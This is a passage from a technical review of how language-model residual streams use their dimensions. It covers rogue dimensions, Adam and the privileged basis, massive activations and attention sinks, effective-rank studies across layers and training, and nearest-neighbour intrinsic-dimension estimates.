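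*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) gives a counterexample from language, the large Pythia models, whose embedding spaces are isotropic. This isotropy comes from the final LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the unembedding, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and so can shrink a rogue dimension. The residual stream may still be anisotropic in the middle of the network, where Pythia models also have massive activations.

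*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) combines token frequency with an account of how models learn. Late in training, the embeddings of frequent tokens in Pythia and SmolLM2 moved around much less than those of rare tokens. The paper models the representations as points near a curved surface. Points that stay close to a centre cover only a small, nearly flat patch, so the surface's curvature has little influence on what the model learns. Training then mostly amplifies directions along the surface.

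To test this, they estimated those directions from activations at several stages of training. Training gradients were unusually strong along them, and much more uneven than along the same number of directions perpendicular to the surface. This supports the idea that training reinforces directions already in use. The result doesn't explain why one coordinate reaches 180, and the link with token frequency was weak or absent in the two EuroBERT models they examined.

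### Why the large values fall on single coordinates

None of these explanations accounts for the alignment with individual coordinates. A shared direction could point anywhere, and a random direction in a stream of width 768 would spread across all the coordinates. When some coordinates stand out, researchers say the stream has a privileged basis.

Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which compares the fourth power of the deviations from the mean with the square of the variance:

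kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²

An activation's kurtosis can be calculated by treating its coordinates as a sample of numbers. It is 3 if the coordinates follow a normal distribution and close to the number of coordinates if only one is non-zero. The trained model's kurtosis, averaged over many tokens, was far above 3.

Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two possible causes of the outliers. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm, which treats coordinates separately, with a version that does not. Rounding errors might also favour keeping large and small values in different coordinates, so the team trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The outliers disappeared from the stream and reappeared inside the layers, in the coordinates where the weights are stored. This suggests that the cause is Adam, which adjusts the size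 of each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

Later experiments have largely confirmed this. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler algorithm that has no preferred axes. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed at the normal value with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD in small GPT-2 models. They also built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before processing them. Models trained with it had almost no outlier coordinates and performed just as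 well.

Kurtosis doesn't measure how many dimensions a model uses. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the trained model's activations, the kurtosis fell to 3, even though a rotation doesn't change the spectrum or any cosine similarities. A stream can therefore have one direction that holds most of the variance without having any outlier coordinates. Large values line up with coordinates because of Adam, but a dominant direction may have other causes.

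### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations are larger than rogue dimensions, but they occur on only a few tokens, whereas rogue dimensions are large on most. Sun and colleagues first studied massive activations systematically in 2024, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings. An activation typically contains fewer than ten such values, always at the same coordinates. They usually occur on the first token, a full stop or a line break, and their size is almost the same whatever the text. They appear in the early layers, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and shrink in the last few layers.

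*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's activation is about as large as the others. At layer 7, the rescaling step before the MLP layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and the first token's activation is concentrated on coordinates with large factors. The MLP layer then amplifies it further and adds the result to the stream, where it stays. This makes the first token's activation hundreds or thousands of times as large as the others.

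From then on, its direction is almost the same for every input. Qwen3-4B has no special start-of-text token, so the first token is an ordinary word that differs between texts. The network must therefore be mapping these different words to nearly the same direction.

Shi and colleagues found a single layer of this kind in models of several families and sizes, but there are exceptions. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that massive activations build up in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start out with activations with large norms, and the model shrinks all but the first token's.

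Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. Kaul and colleagues found that in models such as Llama, 98% of attention heads attend most to the first token. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. The first token is a suitable place for the unneeded weight because every later token can attend to it, and a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the stream. A massive activation gives the first token a distinctive, constant direction that heads can learn to match.

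Kaul and colleagues changed the attention formula so that the weights could add up to less than 1. The share of cases in which the first token received the most attention fell from 53% to 2%, with no loss of performance. The outlier coordinates on other tokens remained, so attention sinks can't be their main cause.

### How one token compresses a layer

Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that the spectrum of a text's activations has much lower entropy in the middle layers than at either end of the network. They suggested that the middle layers remove irrelevant information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation on one token is enough to cause such a drop.

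They stack the activations of a single text as the rows of a matrix X, without centring. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the highest total that ‖Xv‖² can reach for any direction v, so any particular choice of v gives a lower bound. They choose the direction of the first token's activation. Let M be that token's squared length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The first token contributes all of M to the total. Each other token contributes its squared length times the squared cosine of its angle to the first, which adds up to some fraction α of R. Therefore:

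σ₁² ≥ M + αR

All the squared singular values together add up to M + R, so the top direction's share is at least:

p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

For a given p, the entropy is highest if the remaining share is divided equally among the other directions. If X has rank r, this gives:

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens whose activations are mutually orthogonal, and the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. The top direction's share of the total squared length is 99.9%, and the effective rank computed from squared singular values is about 1.01. If the first activation were only 100 times as long, the effective rank would be about 2.5. Without the first token, it would be 999. Centring wouldn't help, because subtracting the mean removes only about a thousandth of the long activation.

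In six models with up to about 8 billion parameters, the norm of the first token's activation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the same layers where the entropy dropped. Layer-to-layer changes in the norm and the entropy had a correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy almost equalled the theoretical limit. This match is little evidence about the other tokens, because a top share near 100% forces the entropy towards zero regardless of their activations.

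The result also helps resolve a disagreement about where anisotropy is greatest. Ethayarajh found that it peaks in GPT-2's last layer, while *The Shape of Learning* (2023) reports a peak in the middle layers of models that generate text. *The Shape of Learning* measures anisotropy by the top direction's share of the squared singular values, so a token vector 1,000 times as long as another gets a million times the weight. Ethayarajh used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the first token counts no more than any other.

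### What remains without the outliers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activations from Llama 3 8B to test whether they cause the drop in entropy. These activations arise in the model's first MLP layer, so the team deleted only what that layer adds to the first token. The first token's activation then stayed within twice the length of the others. Entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the team had to intervene at every stage where the massive activations grew. The link to attention sinks is less consistent than the link to entropy, since the sinks persisted in some models after the compression had gone.

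The drop in the middle layers is therefore almost entirely due to outliers. It is less clear how spread out the remaining activations are, because the paper gives these entropies in bits but labels some of its plots as normalised. If the unit is bits, an entropy of 0.5 means an effective rank of only 1.4. If the entropies are normalised to a maximum of 1, it means an effective rank equal to the square root of the maximum rank, or 20 out of 400. Either figure would understate the variety among tokens, because the team didn't centre the activations.

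After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five of the 768 coordinates, the average similarity was at most 0.25, which implies that the shared vector accounts for no more than about a quarter of the squared length. Less than 1% of the coordinates therefore produced most of the narrow cone. This removes a reason to think that the stream uses very few dimensions, but it doesn't show that activations use all of the other 763, since they can have a low average similarity and still lie in a fairly small subspace. The effective rank of 656 that Wang and colleagues report for GPT-2 small, after filtering out unusually long activations, is more direct evidence that they don't lie in such a subspace.

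Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless believe that the compression is useful. Across 32 tasks such as classification and retrieval, activations from the middle layers worked 10% to 20% better than those from early or late layers. They suggest that a compressed representation makes such tasks easier. The compression and the best performance do occur at similar depths, but the explanation is doubtful. Their own theorem shows that one token can produce the low entropy by itself, while the others remain as varied as before. The middle layers may work better because their activations encode what a text means and are not yet specialized for predicting the next word.

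### Space or fixed bias

Outliers take up few directions. Timkey and van Schijndel found between one and five rogue dimensions in each of the models they studied. Elhage and colleagues used a looser definition, counting every coordinate that ever exceeded 6 in a sample of about 131,000 tokens, and found 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a typical layer, or 2% to 5%. Massive activations occur in only a few coordinates on a few tokens. They make up almost all of the first token's state, but in a model that reads from left to right, this token can't receive information from any other, so the model loses little by using it for something else.

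The best evidence that massive activations serve as fixed biases comes from two tests by Sun and colleagues, which Fahradyan and colleagues describe. Setting the massive activations to zero badly damaged the models, but setting them to their average over many texts made almost no difference. The models therefore depend on these values but get hardly any information from how they vary.

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that this constant also makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances in its input. An MLP neuron behaves differently on either side of a boundary, and a large fixed value can push activations far from such boundaries. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations cut accuracy from 41% to 21% and made predictions less stable under deliberately chosen disturbances, while zeroing six random activations changed little. However, random activations are small, so zeroing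 them is a much milder intervention, and a badly damaged model might be unstable for many other reasons.

These results seem to conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that zeroing rogue dimensions hardly affects GPT-2. The results probably differ because Timkey and van Schijndel intervened in the last layers, where little computation is left that could depend on a constant. Massive activations matter in the middle layers, where many heads use them to find the first token.

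Models can also do without at least some outliers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that GPT-2 models without LayerNorm no longer develop an unusually long vector at the first token. Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates that keep the first token's direction fixed as it enters the attention layers of Qwen3-4B, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%. This suggests that a fixed direction slightly hurts performance.

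Outlier coordinates cause a larger problem when a model's weights are stored at low precision. To save memory, engineers often store each weight in only 4 bits, which allows 16 different values. If a few weights are very large, as those that produce outlier coordinates tend to be, the 16 values have to cover a wide range, and most other weights get rounded to nearly the same number. When Kaul and colleagues applied a basic 4-bit method to GPT-2 small, its perplexity rose from 38 to 4,456. The perplexity of a GPT-2 model that they trained with both of their changes, to the attention formula and to Adam, rose only from 16.3 to 17.1.

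## The spread of variance across layers, training and model width

If extreme outliers are excluded, the residual streams of most trained language models vary along most of their directions. In the broadest survey, Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of around 90% of the width. The attention layers' outputs to the stream are much more concentrated, with an effective rank of around 60%. Both figures depend on the formula used to calculate effective rank, and the spread of variance also changes considerably during training.

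### The stream and what the layers add to it

Wang and colleagues took their samples of 10 million activations at three places in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the stream after both additions. They studied GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, along with a few other models as checks. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, an English collection of web pages, code and scientific papers.

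In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream's effective rank hardly changes with depth. It is 3,664 out of 4,096 at layer 7, 3,611 at layer 15 and 3,634 at layer 23. The attention output's effective rank rises slowly over the same layers, from 2,351 to 2,654. The table gives the effective rank in the middle layer of several models as a percentage of the width.

| Model and text | Width | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
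|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 85% | 92% | 67% |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 86% | 77% | 57% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 91% | 88% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 88% | about 90% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 77% | 87% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 4,096 | 49% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 39% | 58% | 44% |

Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-8B on code, are exceptions to the pattern that Wang and colleagues describe as consistent across models. In both cases, the stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output that feeds into it. This can happen if a few directions build up far more variance than the rest over many layers. The low effective rank would then reflect those few directions, and the others could be as active as in any other model.

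Effective rank doesn't show whether later layers need all these directions. Wang and colleagues tested this in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B by keeping only the n directions of highest variance and running the rest of the model on the result. They compared the prediction loss with the loss of the intact model and with the loss after setting the activation to zero:

fraction recovered = (loss at zero − loss with n directions) / (loss at zero − original loss)

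Recovering 99% took 96.9% of the dimensions (about 3,970) for the residual stream, 95.3% for the MLP output, and only 39.1% (about 1,600) for the attention output.

The real contrast is probably even larger, because the remaining 1% is a share of different amounts of damage. Setting the whole stream to zero destroys everything the earlier layers computed, so 1% of that damage is still a noticeable rise in loss. Deleting one attention layer's output does much less harm, so 1% of that harm is tiny, yet 39.1% of the dimensions were enough to stay within it.

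The 96.9% figure is an upper limit on the share of dimensions the model needs at this layer. Wang and colleagues chose directions by their variance, and a subspace chosen for its effect on the output could be smaller. Still, the test rules out the simplest kind of unused capacity, a large block of low-variance directions that has no effect on the output.

### What the figure of 90% depends on

Wang and colleagues' 90% is an effective rank over singular values. The effective rank over variances would be lower, by an amount that depends on the shape of the spectrum. If the logarithms of the singular values follow a normal distribution and each measure is expressed as a fraction of the width, the effective rank over variances is the fourth power of the effective rank over singular values, and the participation ratio is the eighth power.

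Under this assumption, an effective rank of 90% over singular values corresponds to 66% over variances and a participation ratio of 43%. The attention output's effective rank of 60% over singular values corresponds to 13% over variances and a participation ratio of 2%. Many models have a few dominant directions, which would lower the participation ratio much further.

The 90% also depends on leaving out extremely long activations. Suppose a stream of width 4,096 varies equally in every direction, except that one token in 1,000 has an activation 1,000 times as long as the others, always in the same direction. The effective rank computed from the singular values would then be about 490, or 12% of the width. In models with massive activations, the effective rank can therefore be close to the full width or a small fraction of it, depending on whether those activations are filtered out.

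Another of the team's measurements also suggests that few directions have close to zero variance. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, every singular value of the stream and of the MLP output was more than 1% of the largest one. For the attention output, only 74.7% of the singular values were above that threshold. However, the threshold is low, because a direction at 1% has only 0.01% of the variance of the strongest direction.

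### Why attention outputs have a lower rank

Each attention layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads, and each head produces 128 numbers per token, for a total of 4,096, which is also the width of the residual stream. A matrix called the output projection maps these numbers into the stream. If every head wrote to 128 directions of its own, the attention output could span all 4,096 dimensions.

To find out where the variance is lost, Wang and colleagues split it into two factors. For any direction e in the stream, let v be the vector that results from applying the output projection W to e. Then:

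variance of the output along e = (variance of the heads' numbers along v) × ‖v‖²

Here the variance along v is taken along the unit vector in that direction. The first factor measures how much the heads vary, and the second how strongly the projection passes this variation on. In the strongest directions, the output's spectrum closely follows the heads' variation. The projection makes an already uneven spectrum more uneven by shrinking the weakest directions, which is the main reason the spectrum falls off there.

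Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because heads share directions. The heads' dimensions add up to exactly the width of the stream, so if any heads overlap, a single attention layer leaves part of the stream almost untouched. Other layers can still use that part, because the MLP layers write to nearly all directions and other attention layers may write to different ones.

Experiments with sparse autoencoders also support this conclusion. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Training usually starts with features in random directions, and some of them stay "dead", meaning they never become active. In an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the attention output of Llama's middle layer, about 16,000 were dead. When Wang and colleagues instead started all the features in the space spanned by the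 768 directions of highest variance, only about 4 were dead.

Low rank can't be the only cause of dead features. The streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, but in one set of autoencoders with 32,768 features, 46% of the features were dead at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23.

The design of the attention layers also affects the rank of the stream. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained three 0.6-billion-parameter models that differed only in the number and width of the heads in their full-attention layers, which can attend to the whole text. These layers had 16 heads of 128 dimensions, 8 of 256 or 4 of 512. The three models had nearly the same loss after pretraining, but on long prompts the ones with wider heads generally had a higher effective rank in the middle layers. This difference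 appeared before the researchers trained the models on long texts. It remained when they froze the attention weights during that training, so later changes to those weights can't explain it.

The roles of attention and MLP layers also depend on the task. In *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, Kang (2026) studied how the two types of layer change the stream's effective rank in toy transformers. Attention was largely sufficient for a task that required looking up the value stored under a key, but the model relied heavily on both types of layer for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

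### The spread within a single prompt

Except for Tokui and colleagues' figures, all these figures for trained language models describe large collections of text. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) measured the effective rank of one multiple-choice prompt at a time. For each layer, Eliasof subtracted the average over the prompt's tokens and calculated how evenly the remaining variance was spread. In all 14 models, from four families, the effective rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. This dip was absent at the start of training and developed later.

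Eliasof proposes that the model first compresses the prompt into a shared summary and then expands it to compare the possible answers. Results from the late layers offer some support for this. On yes-or-no questions, the tokens of the answer options varied together with those of the context, while on many knowledge questions, the different options varied more with one another. The dip is weaker evidence because a massive activation on the first token could also produce it.

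The per-prompt dip is compatible with the nearly constant 90% in Llama, because a model can use different directions for different prompts. In Chun and colleagues' sample of single tokens from many sentences, the participation ratio even peaked around the middle of the network.

### Three phases of training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank during the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers released many intermediate versions. They ran each version on 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the last token's activation at the last layer. They calculated effective rank from variances, so their figures aren't comparable with the 90% figure.

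The loss fell almost steadily throughout training, while the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It first fell rapidly while the learning rate was still ramping up and the models were producing repetitive text that ignored the context. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. In the compression-seeking phase that followed, variance became concentrated in the leading directions again. The same sequence appeared in the intermediate layers and in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

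The models seemed to learn different things in these phases. Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with a lookup method that finds the longest match for the preceding words in the training data and predicts what came next. Most of these matches were at most five tokens long, so agreement with the method suggests that a model has memorised short phrases. Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end and then levelled off. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases.

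To explain the phases, the team analysed a much simpler model, in which one linear map turns each input into a feature vector and a second turns that vector into class scores. Some classes were much more common than others, as words are in text, and the feature vector had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Training first separated the common classes and aligned the main directions of the two maps. It then spread the features out, which made predictions for the common classes more confident and raised the effective rank. When the model began to learn the rare classes, no unused directions were left, so it reused existing ones. Each direction grew in proportion to its current strength, so the strongest grew fastest and the effective rank fell.

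The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the features had enough dimensions. With squared error instead of the usual loss, the effective rank only rose and then levelled off. In the simple model, compression therefore results from limited width. The same may be true of language models, which have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions in the stream, but the analysis leaves out attention, nonlinear layers and interactions between inputs.

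Effective rank depends only on shares of the variance, so it can fall even if the weaker directions lose no variance, as when the strongest directions grow and the others stay the same. In the simple model, both tracked directions grew during compression, one faster than the other.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, later found the same rise and fall in models of a different design, with 254 million parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The effective rank rose early in training and fell later, at different times in different layers. Kang also saw compression in toy models. When these models learned modular addition well enough to solve unseen problems, the late layers of the stream compressed much more than the early ones. With the first layer frozen, the compression moved to later layers, and the model still generalised.

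### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Further training after pretraining can raise or lower the effective rank, depending on the method. Li and colleagues measured it at successive stages of Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and again during direct preference optimization, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns rewards for answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to maths problems.

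The fall in effective rank came with a narrower range of solutions. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems from a maths competition than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model explore. This may be so, but reinforcement learning also directly makes favoured answers more likely, which would reduce variety regardless of the rank.

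The rise in effective rank during fine-tuning shows that pretraining hadn't pushed it to its limit. But this is weak evidence that the model had unused directions, because a model can raise its effective rank by spreading variance more evenly across the directions it already uses.

### Whether use grows with width

If models needed only a fixed number of dimensions, widening them would leave the extra dimensions unused. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) tested a version of this idea inside the MLP layers. They trained Llama-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters and varied the number of neurons in each MLP layer from one to eight times the width of the residual stream, which stayed at 512 or 768 dimensions.

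The effective rank of the neurons' activity, calculated over variances, grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons, with exponents between 0.87 and 1.07. The participation ratio grew more slowly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60. According to these fits, multiplying the number of neurons by eight multiplies the effective rank by 6 to 9 but the participation ratio by only 2.3 to 3.5. The fits for the participation ratio are poor, explaining only about a quarter of the variation in two of the three model sizes.

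Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mostly adds directions with little variance, and that the layers could often be narrower than usual. The first conclusion follows from their measurements, but the second also assumes that directions with little variance matter little. The loss-recovery test contradicts that assumption for the residual stream and MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B.

Two of Wang and colleagues' models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 2.8B, allow a rough comparison for the stream itself, because they were trained on the same data in the same order. The larger model's stream is 3.3 times as wide, and its effective rank in the middle layer is 3.5 times as high (2,327 compared with 662), so it spreads its variance over at least as large a share of its width. The larger model also has more layers and parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

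Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, got a very different result with small transformers and artificial data. Their sequences came from three simulated agents playing a game of telephone, in which each agent's output became the next one's input. To predict the sequence, an ideal observer has to estimate each agent's hidden state and latest action. Each agent has nine possible combinations of state and action, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the observer needs 8 numbers per agent, or 24 in total. An observer that treated the three agents as a single system would need 728.

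Ehrlich and colleagues trained models with streams of 60, 120 and 240 dimensions on this process. At every width, five principal components held 80% of the variance at the final layer, and the number needed for 95% also stayed about the same. Changing the process had a much larger effect than changing the width. With the width fixed at 120, the number of components rose with the number of agents, and for three or more agents it was within one of the number needed for separate estimates for each agent.

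Another experiment used two interacting agents whose behaviour was partly hidden from the model, which meant the model could no longer take the shortcut of tracking each agent separately. The average number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance rose from 16 to 27, although the width of the stream hadn't changed.

These results are compatible with those for Pythia. The artificial process has at most a few dozen quantities worth tracking, which fit even in the narrowest stream. Natural text has so many more that a wider model can always represent additional ones. The two studies also used different measures. Ehrlich and colleagues ignored the last 5% or 20% of the variance, so their wider models could have used many additional directions weakly without changing the count. Those directions would have increased an effective rank.

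### Variance and function

Ehrlich and colleagues point out that measures based on variance can't count features in superposition. A stream with an effective rank of 3,600 might represent 3,600 features, or many times that number along overlapping directions. If the spectrum is nearly flat, adding a feature may hardly change it. Effective rank therefore can't show how close a stream is to the point where adding a feature would do more harm than good.

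A wide spread of variance does not show that the directions contain anything useful. The effective rank collapses at the start of training, so a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, must have a higher effective rank than the same network just after the collapse.

Comparisons between trained models don't show a consistent link between rank and ability either. In Tokui and colleagues' experiment, the 0.6-billion-parameter models with the widest heads had a higher effective rank than those with the narrowest, and they did better on a test of finding information in long texts, averaging 41 out of 100 compared with 31. But of the four models Cheng and colleagues compared, the one trained on formal logic before language had the lowest effective rank in the compression phase, and it averaged 87% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77% for a model without preliminary training.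 It also lost less accuracy when the team removed 40% of its weights. They trained only one full-length model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

Li and colleagues' models also behaved much like GPT-2 in Quemy's tests. Keeping only the top 50 directions reduced accuracy on SciQ to about 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while removing only those 50 barely changed the original accuracy.

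## Intrinsic dimension estimated from nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods usually estimate the intrinsic dimension of the residual stream at between 5 and a few dozen, in models whose streams are 768 to 4,096 dimensions wide. Dividing the estimate by the width gives some of the lowest published figures for the share of the stream a model uses, often 1% to 3%. The estimates are easy to reproduce, but they are a poor guide to how much of the width is free, and researchers have recently disputed what the methods measure.

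### The rise and fall across layers

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to networks that classify images. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell towards the output. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues reported a similar early peak in transformers trained on images and protein sequences, followed by a valley and sometimes a weaker second peak. They looked at only one language model, on one data set.

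In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) compared five language models: OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B. All five have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The researchers drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. They chose the last token because only its state can contain information about the whole sequence. They applied GRIDE to groups of 10,000 sequences, usually using the distances to roughly the 32nd and 64th neighbours.

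The estimates were on the order of 10 in all five models. In four of them, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while OPT's peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the final layer was smaller in every model except OLMo, where it was as high as the first. The team also tried sequences of 128 tokens on two of the models and got very similar results.

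The peak seems to depend on what models learn about language. When the team shuffled the tokens of each collection, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the estimates stayed low in every layer. During Pythia's training, the estimates rose in all layers and the peak became sharper. The comparison with shuffled text is slightly uneven because the team chose the neighbours separately for each condition. For Llama on Wikipedia text, they used the 64th and 128th neighbours for normal text but the 16th and 32nd for shuffled text. This difference probably matters little, since halving or doubling these neighbour numbers hardly changed the results for normal text.

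To find out what the model represents at the peak, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a sentence from the activations at one layer. Around the peak, probes became less accurate at predicting how long a sentence was and which words it contained. Their accuracy was at or near its highest for predicting whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense and whether it described two events in a plausible order. The accuracy of classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off there.

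Sequences that were close together at the peak had been far apart in the first layer, and sequences that were close at one model's peak tended to be close at another's. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak is where models first form an abstract representation of the text. Valeriani and colleagues had placed this step in the valley after the peak, but they averaged over all tokens, which may explain the difference.

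Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and average prediction error. This is modest evidence, since the 15 data points come from only five models. The team also didn't intervene on the peak, so it isn't known whether the models need the extra dimensions or whether those dimensions merely accompany the change in content.

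### From 20 dimensions to 1–3% of the width

The figure of 1–3% comes from Mabrok's study of six smaller models, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026). Mabrok recorded the stream at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 activations per layer, and estimated the dimension with TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator. The table gives the highest estimate in any layer after the embedding.

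| Model | Width | TwoNN peak | TwoNN peak as share of width | Maximum likelihood peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% | 25.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% | 29.1 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% | 29.8 |

The estimated dimension hardly changes from model to model, so its share of the width falls mainly because the width grows. Mabrok calls this share "utilization" and takes it as a sign that the late layers could be much narrower.

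Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found a similar range in 28 models with widths from 768 to 4,096, with most estimates between 5 and 37. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and simple template tasks, and recorded activations at the last token of each prompt. The estimated dimension of the MLP outputs clearly rose and then fell across the layers, while that of the residual stream changed more smoothly. On a set of science questions, the largest jump in accuracy came just after the dimension of the MLP outputs peaked.

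Joshi and colleagues interpret this as the model compressing its representation shortly before it commits to an answer, though they stress that the evidence is only correlational. On arithmetic problems, by contrast, the larger Pythia models' accuracy began to rise where the stream's dimension was at a low point.

Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia models with widths of 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120, and found that the peak intrinsic dimension was higher in the larger models, but not in proportion to the width. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) cites estimates for the embedding matrix, which supplies the stream's first content, of 25 in Pythia 410M and 122 in Pythia 12B. Both are about 2.4% of the width, so the embedding matrix's dimension did grow in proportion to the width.

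### Why high dimensions come out too low

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator on data of known dimension. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from a ball, 20 times for each dimension. Both methods underestimated the dimension, and the gap grew rapidly as the true dimension increased. Using more neighbours didn't remove the bias.

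The estimators assume that data evenly fill the neighbourhood around each point. In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours are far away, so the data can thin out or end within that neighbourhood. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* notes that many data sets need a very large sample to keep such a neighbourhood from reaching the edge of the shape the data lie on.

For 1,800 normally distributed points, the sample size in Mabrok's study, TwoNN should give an estimate of about 150 if the points vary equally in 768 directions, and about 250 if they vary equally in 2,048. Both estimates are far too low, but still far above 20. To get an estimate of 20, the points would have to vary equally in only about 25 directions.

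The bias therefore can't explain Mabrok's results by itself. Real activations are far from evenly spread, but they could still use every direction, for example if most of the variance lay in a few directions or if the activations formed many small clusters.

*Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) gives a limit, derived by Eckmann and Ruelle, on how high an older measure called the correlation dimension can go for a given sample size. With 10,000 points the value can be at most 8, and a value of 20 would take 10 billion points. The limit assumes that one counts neighbours within a tenth of the data's diameter, so it doesn't apply to methods that use ratios of distances. Facco and colleagues used such a method to recover a dimension of 14 from 2,500 points.

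The estimates can also be too high. In high dimensions, a few points near the centre of the data can be among the nearest neighbours of many others. The study of token embeddings found that a group of unusually short vectors does this and inflates the estimates, so the figures of 25 and 122 may be too high.

### Whether a layer can raise the dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the estimates can't be used even to compare layers, because the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next. Such comparisons would still work if the bias were constant.

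Their argument uses the fact that a network's layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that, for any two points x and x′:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Linear maps, the usual activation functions and the rescaling steps have this property in practice. Standard attention has it as long as its inputs are bounded.

The dimension at a point x describes how quickly the probability μ of landing in a ball around x shrinks with the ball's radius r:

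d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r goes to 0

If the probability shrinks like rᵈ, this limit is d. TwoNN, GRIDE and the maximum likelihood estimator all aim at this quantity.

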